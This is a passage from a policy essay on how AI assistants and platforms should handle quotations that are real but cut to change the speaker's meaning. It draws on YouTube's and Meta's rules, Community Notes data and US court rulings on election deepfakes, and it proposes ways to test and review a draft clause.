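YouTube has a separate clause for old footage passed off as showing a current event, again only where the potential harm is egregious. The elections page gives the example of a video that makes a head of state appear to have approved of a violent conflict. An old speech passed off as current could therefore break the rules even if it was uncut, while a clip that leaves out a condition the speaker stated usually would not. The library posts would be allowed under both clauses because the harm would not be egregious.

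A high threshold makes sense for YouTube, whose main remedy is to take down videos that people have already published. An assistant can put the missing words back before anyone sees the post, which burdens the user much less than a removal. YouTube's rule is therefore a better precedent for deciding when to ban an account than for deciding what an assistant should write.

### Meta's "missing context" label

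A rating in Meta's fact-checking programme came closer to describing the problem. In August 2020, Rappler reported, Facebook gave its outside fact-checkers two new ratings, "altered" and "missing context". Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, last updated in May 2024, defines "missing context" as content that "implies a false claim without directly stating it".

The guidelines sort misleading uses of genuine material by what someone has done with it. Cutting "not" out of a recording of "I will not do X" counts as altered, because it reverses the meaning. Joining genuine excerpts of someone's speech in a way that changes their meaning but doesn't reverse it counts as missing context. Presenting authentic footage as proof of an unrelated event counts as false.

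These distinctions are useful, but fact-checkers might still disagree about whether removing the clinic reverses the councillor's meaning or only changes it. Their decision can affect how widely a post is distributed. According to Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation*, the company reduces the distribution of posts rated false or altered, but generally only labels those rated as missing context.

The definition also excludes clips of authentic speech by politicians, including quotations in text. If a town councillor counts as a politician, the one rating that describes the library posts would not have applied to them. The guidelines don't explain the exclusion, but the most likely reason seems to be that Meta is reluctant to judge political arguments. A new AI rule that copied this definition would also leave out politicians, the speakers people most often accuse each other of misquoting.

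In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, from April of that year, confirms that the company no longer works with American fact-checking organizations or shows fact-checking labels to people there. American users can instead write Community Notes, which add context to a post. Meta publishes a note only if contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful.

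That condition makes it difficult for one political side to control the notes, but it also keeps many from appearing. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) compares Meta's figures of more than 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, or about 0.036 notes per contributor. Some of the shortfall is normal for volunteer projects, in which a few people do most of the work. On X, which has a similar system, about 10% of submitted notes are published. On Instagram, notes covered only 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, according to *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026).

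In September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. Bell (2026), in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*, reported that the company suggested its work with traditional fact-checkers could end. Meta's Oversight Board asked it to keep both Community Notes and fact-checking, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

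These figures cover false posts in general, and notes may work better on quotations, since anyone can check a transcript. The figures still give a company reason to be wary of relying on others to correct misleading quotations. A post about a small town's councillor is unlikely to attract enough contributors from both sides to agree on a note.

### What American judges objected to

In September 2024 California passed two laws against deceptive election media. One, AB 2839, let almost anyone who received such material sue whoever distributed it. It covered digitally made or modified audio and video that falsely seemed authentic, showed candidates doing or saying things they had not, and was "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. Christopher Kohls, who had used an AI-generated voice to parody Kamala Harris, challenged the law the day it was signed.

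In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the law. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he objected to how the law pursued it. Several of his objections are useful to anyone drafting a rule about quotations.

He thought the harm standard was too vague because it depended on who was watching. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and repel everyone else. When he asked whether the Harris parody broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position, even though that video had started the case.

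Before adopting a clause, a company could show several reviewers the library posts that prompted it and ask each of them separately whether the clause applies. If they can't agree on that case, they are unlikely to agree on harder ones.

Mendez also found that the law was one-sided, since it punished deceptive media that damaged a candidate but not media that helped one. A rule about quotations can have the same flaw if it refers to smearing or discrediting people. Suppose the councillor had said, "I'd love to keep the library open, but I'll vote to close it." The councillor's own staff might ask for posts quoting only the first half. Those posts would mislead voters as badly as the earlier library posts do, so a fair clause would treat both requests alike.

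The law allowed parody if it carried a disclaimer, but the required lettering was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". An AI company could base its exception for satire on whether people will recognize the joke, and accept a label as one way of making sure they do.

An intent requirement does not necessarily cure vague wording. AB 2839 applied only to people who distributed the material knowingly and with malice, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. A court still struck the law down, treating an intention to deceive as insufficient on its own to remove constitutional protection from false speech. The malice requirement also did not clarify what counted as electoral harm.

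In January 2026 another federal judge, Shanlyn Park, struck down a similar law in Hawaii. It banned distributing deceptive media in "reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes her concern that speakers would have to rely on "their own risk assessment" and that officials could enforce the law against views they disliked. For edited versions of existing recordings, the law's safe harbour also required a citation to the unedited original. Although the law was badly drafted, this requirement was sensible, and an assistant can voluntarily do the same by linking to the source.

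These rulings don't bind AI companies, because the First Amendment restricts governments and a private company may refuse to write almost anything. They also concern fabricated speech, so neither law would have applied to an accurate transcript of five genuine words. Their reasoning about notice and uneven enforcement still matters to anyone who has to follow or apply a rule. The content clause avoids the harm standard because it depends on what readers would think the councillor said, which a reviewer can compare with the minutes. Applying the terms "materially" and "ordinary reader" still requires judgement.

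The other California law, AB 2655, offers little guidance on wording. It would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) blocked its enforcement against X and the video platform Rumble because the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Mendez did not rule on the free speech claims. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California has asked an appeals court to reverse the judgment. The latest filing listed on the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by Kohls's lawyers, is from March 2026.

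### Should the category have its own name?

A company could add the content clause to its policy as a named category of misuse, or rely on its existing bans on misleading people. Supporters of a separate category say that users deserve clear notice. Someone who reads that an AI company forbids "misleading information" may not realize that the ban could cover a politician's exact words. A heading such as "Quotations that change the speaker's meaning" would make this clear.

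Opponents can reply that an example would do this just as well. A company could show the library posts under its existing ban, next to an acceptable version that keeps the condition. Most users won't read the policy, so the most important notice is probably the explanation an assistant gives when it restores the missing words.

Consistency is a better argument for a new category. Reviewers should agree more often if they share a definition and a set of worked cases than if they share only the word "misleading". A company can also train its model on those cases and count the model's mistakes, which is difficult if clipped quotations are filed with health hoaxes and forged documents. But the company could get these benefits from an internal tag, without publicly announcing a new offence.

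Supporters also argue that rules against falsehood can miss a quotation whose every word is real. Both YouTube and Meta treated such quotations more leniently when they wrote specific rules. A company that forbids only false statements does have this gap. If a policy already covers misleading statements, the problem is uncertainty about what "misleading" includes, which an explanatory note can reduce.

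Opponents argue that a second clause would forbid little that those broader policies don't already, and that it would invite lawyerly arguments about which one applies. Users may also infer that the company permits any kind of misleading content it hasn't named. Supporters can answer that a general clause may technically cover a request without telling reviewers how to handle it.

A more serious objection is that people will never agree about context. Fact-checkers and the Reagan foundation studied the same five-minute address and disagreed about whether Ontario's advertisement was fair to it. A supporter can concede this and limit the category to clear cases, such as the councillor's quotation, where few people who read the whole sentence would defend the five-word version. If reviewers disagree after seeing the source, the company can let the assistant help. The assistant would then help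 with some misleading posts, but users could at least predict the result.

The objection about refereeing politics is partly about who would use the rule. Politicians already respond to embarrassing quotations by saying they were taken out of context. A named category would give them an official way to complain, and politicians with large staffs would use it more often than their critics. Companies already judge political content under their broader rules, but that only partly answers the objection. A company could discourage weak complaints by asking the person quoted to supply the missing words and explain how they change the meaning. Politicians who object only that a quotation was short or embarrassing could not give that explanation.

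On these arguments, a note with worked examples, backed by an internal tag, offers most of what a separate category would and encourages complainants less. That depends on whether reviewers apply a note as consistently as a clause. A company could test this by giving the same requests to three groups of reviewers: one with only the existing policy, one with the policy and the note, and one with the new clause. If the third group agreed with each other much more often and made fewer mistakes, the case for a separate category would be considerably stronger.

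### Testing a draft

A good test has to separate a change of meaning from the things that often accompany it, such as anger, brevity and a political subject. Matched pairs of requests can do this if the two requests are as alike as possible except that only one preserves the speaker's meaning.

Suppose the councillor's full remark was "I would close the library only if the alternative were closing the clinic, and I'd hate doing it." Two users paste it, say it is too long, and ask for the same furious post with a shorter quotation. One wants to drop the councillor's reluctance, and the other the condition. An assistant that objects to shortened quotations in general will treat both requests the same way.

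Testers can build pairs for the other kinds of request too. A page of four complaints could appear once under the heading "What the councillor says about our library" and once under "The councillor's complaints about the heating bill". An old promise could appear beside this week's vote, once with the promise's date and once without it.

A pair of requests, one misleading and one honest, should count as correct only if the assistant handles both correctly. Suppose an assistant can't detect changes of meaning and objects to any request with probability *r*. It gets the misleading request right with probability *r* and the honest one right with probability 1 − *r*, so it gets both right with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is never more than 25%. Scoring each request separately would give the same assistant an average of 50%, which overstates its ability.

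The testers should run each pair twice, with and without the source. In the second run, the assistant can't know which cut changes the quotation's meaning unless it finds the source, so the right response may be to search or ask. An assistant that refuses without doing either is guessing, even if it turns out to be right.

To check for political bias, testers can change only the speaker's party and send the request again. Invented politicians work better than real ones here, because a real politician's record may also affect the model's response. The test set should include both quotations cut to flatter the speaker and quotations cut to discredit them. It also has to be large enough to detect a difference between parties. If the true rates of wrong refusal were 2% for one party and 8% for the other, then by a standard calculation testers would need roughly 200 honest requests about each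 party to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and with only 20 they would probably miss it.

Human reviewers have to decide the correct answers, so the company needs to know how often they agree. The percentage of requests they agree on can mislead when most requests are fair. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 requests and each flag ten. They both flag the same five and both pass the same 85, so they agree on 90 of the 100. But they agree on only five of the 15 requests that at least one of them flagged.

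Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If *a* is the observed rate of agreement and *e* is the rate expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Both reviewers flag 10% of requests, so by chance they would both flag 1% and both pass 81%, making chance agreement, *e*, 0.82. Kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. No clause can make a model more reliable than the people who wrote its answer key, so a low kappa is a reason to rewrite the clause or add examples before testing any model.

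Some of the reviewers should have opposing politics. A company could then borrow the condition behind Community Notes and use a request as a clear test of misuse only if reviewers who usually disagree both call it misleading. Requests that divide the reviewers belong in a separate contested set, which the company can use to check whether the assistant's answers favour one side, without assuming that each request has a correct answer.

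Testers should report wrong refusals and missed misuse as separate rates. Misuse is probably rare enough that an assistant could miss every case and still get a high overall score. Testers should also count partial help separately from refusals and full help, for example when an assistant shares the quotation but adds a condition the user left out. They should read the finished posts too, because an assistant can accept an honest request and then cut the quotation in a misleading way.

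The company should keep some requests secret from the people who train the model. Otherwise the model may learn to recognize libraries and clinics without learning anything about quotations. It should also repeat the whole test whenever it changes the clause or releases a new model.

### Patterns that one conversation doesn't show

Some misuse is spread across requests that each look harmless, so no single message reveals the plan. A user might ask in one conversation for a sentence to be cut to under 60 characters, and in another for posts based on the shortened version. Someone else might ask for ten letters a day from residents with plausible names, and have 300 by the end of the month.

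A company that reviews the whole account can connect these requests. Anthropic already forbids users to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts or open extra ones to avoid detection. It also forbids using multiple accounts to send similar requests, but only if the requests would break its policy anyway. That limit is sensible because many honest users send similar requests. A newspaper's social media editor may ask for posts about politicians' quotations every working day, and an agency may do the same for twenty clients.

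A reviewer should therefore look for a combination of signs, such as a user repeating a shortened quotation after the assistant has supplied the full one and a growing list of invented residents. Political content alone should never trigger a review, because reading someone's conversations reveals a lot about their opinions, and people may stop asking an assistant about politics if they expect the company to study what they write. A company can reduce both problems by having software look for the pattern first and showing a reviewer only the conversations that contain it.

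Testers can check this kind of review by running simulated accounts for several weeks, some behaving like the newspaper editor and others like the consultant. They should calculate error rates per account, because one mistaken ban can do more damage to a newsroom than dozens of refused posts. They should also record how many messages a simulated operation sends before anyone notices it.

### Exceptions and appeals

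Exceptions work better when they depend on what readers will see rather than on who is asking. A clause that exempts journalists would require proof of employment and would exclude a resident who runs a careful blog. An exception could instead read, again only as an illustration, "This does not apply where the material itself makes the distortion or the joke clear, for example in reporting, teaching, fact-checking or satire." The teacher's labelled posts would then qualify without proof of employment.

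YouTube may allow content that would otherwise break its misinformation rules if the video, audio, title or description supplies additional context, including when the purpose is to condemn, dispute or satirize the misinformation. On its elections page, it also allows exceptions for content in the public interest, such as campaign speeches and parliamentary debates. A similar exception would let an assistant transcribe a speech in which one politician misquotes another, since voters need to know what was said.

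A user might abuse an exception by putting "for educational purposes" in tiny letters under the clipped quotation, or by asking for a label that is easy to crop out. The reviewer should consider what people will understand from the post in the form they are likely to see it. The reviewer should also hold a label to a higher standard on an image that strangers will share than on a worksheet.

The quickest way for a user to appeal is in the conversation itself. If the assistant explains which words it thinks are missing, the user can paste the minutes to show that it is wrong, and the assistant should then change its answer. This will settle most honest mistakes within a minute and cost the company almost nothing.

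If the company warns or suspends a user, it should tell them which clause it applied and which text it objected to, and someone other than the original reviewer should look at the source again. Appeals should be decided quickly during a campaign, because a volunteer who wins one a week after the vote has gained very little. Penalties can start small. YouTube usually gives a first offender a warning, which can expire 90 days after the person completes a short training course, and it may close a channel after three strikes within 90 days.

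The person quoted should be able to complain too, even if they have never used the assistant. The company usually can't remove a post from someone else's website, but it can check whether its model wrote the post and correct the model's behaviour.

Companies should publish how many decisions they reverse on appeal, but a low reversal rate may mean either that reviewers are usually right or that people they have wronged don't bother to appeal. To tell these apart, a company could have different reviewers check a random sample of unchallenged decisions against the original sources.
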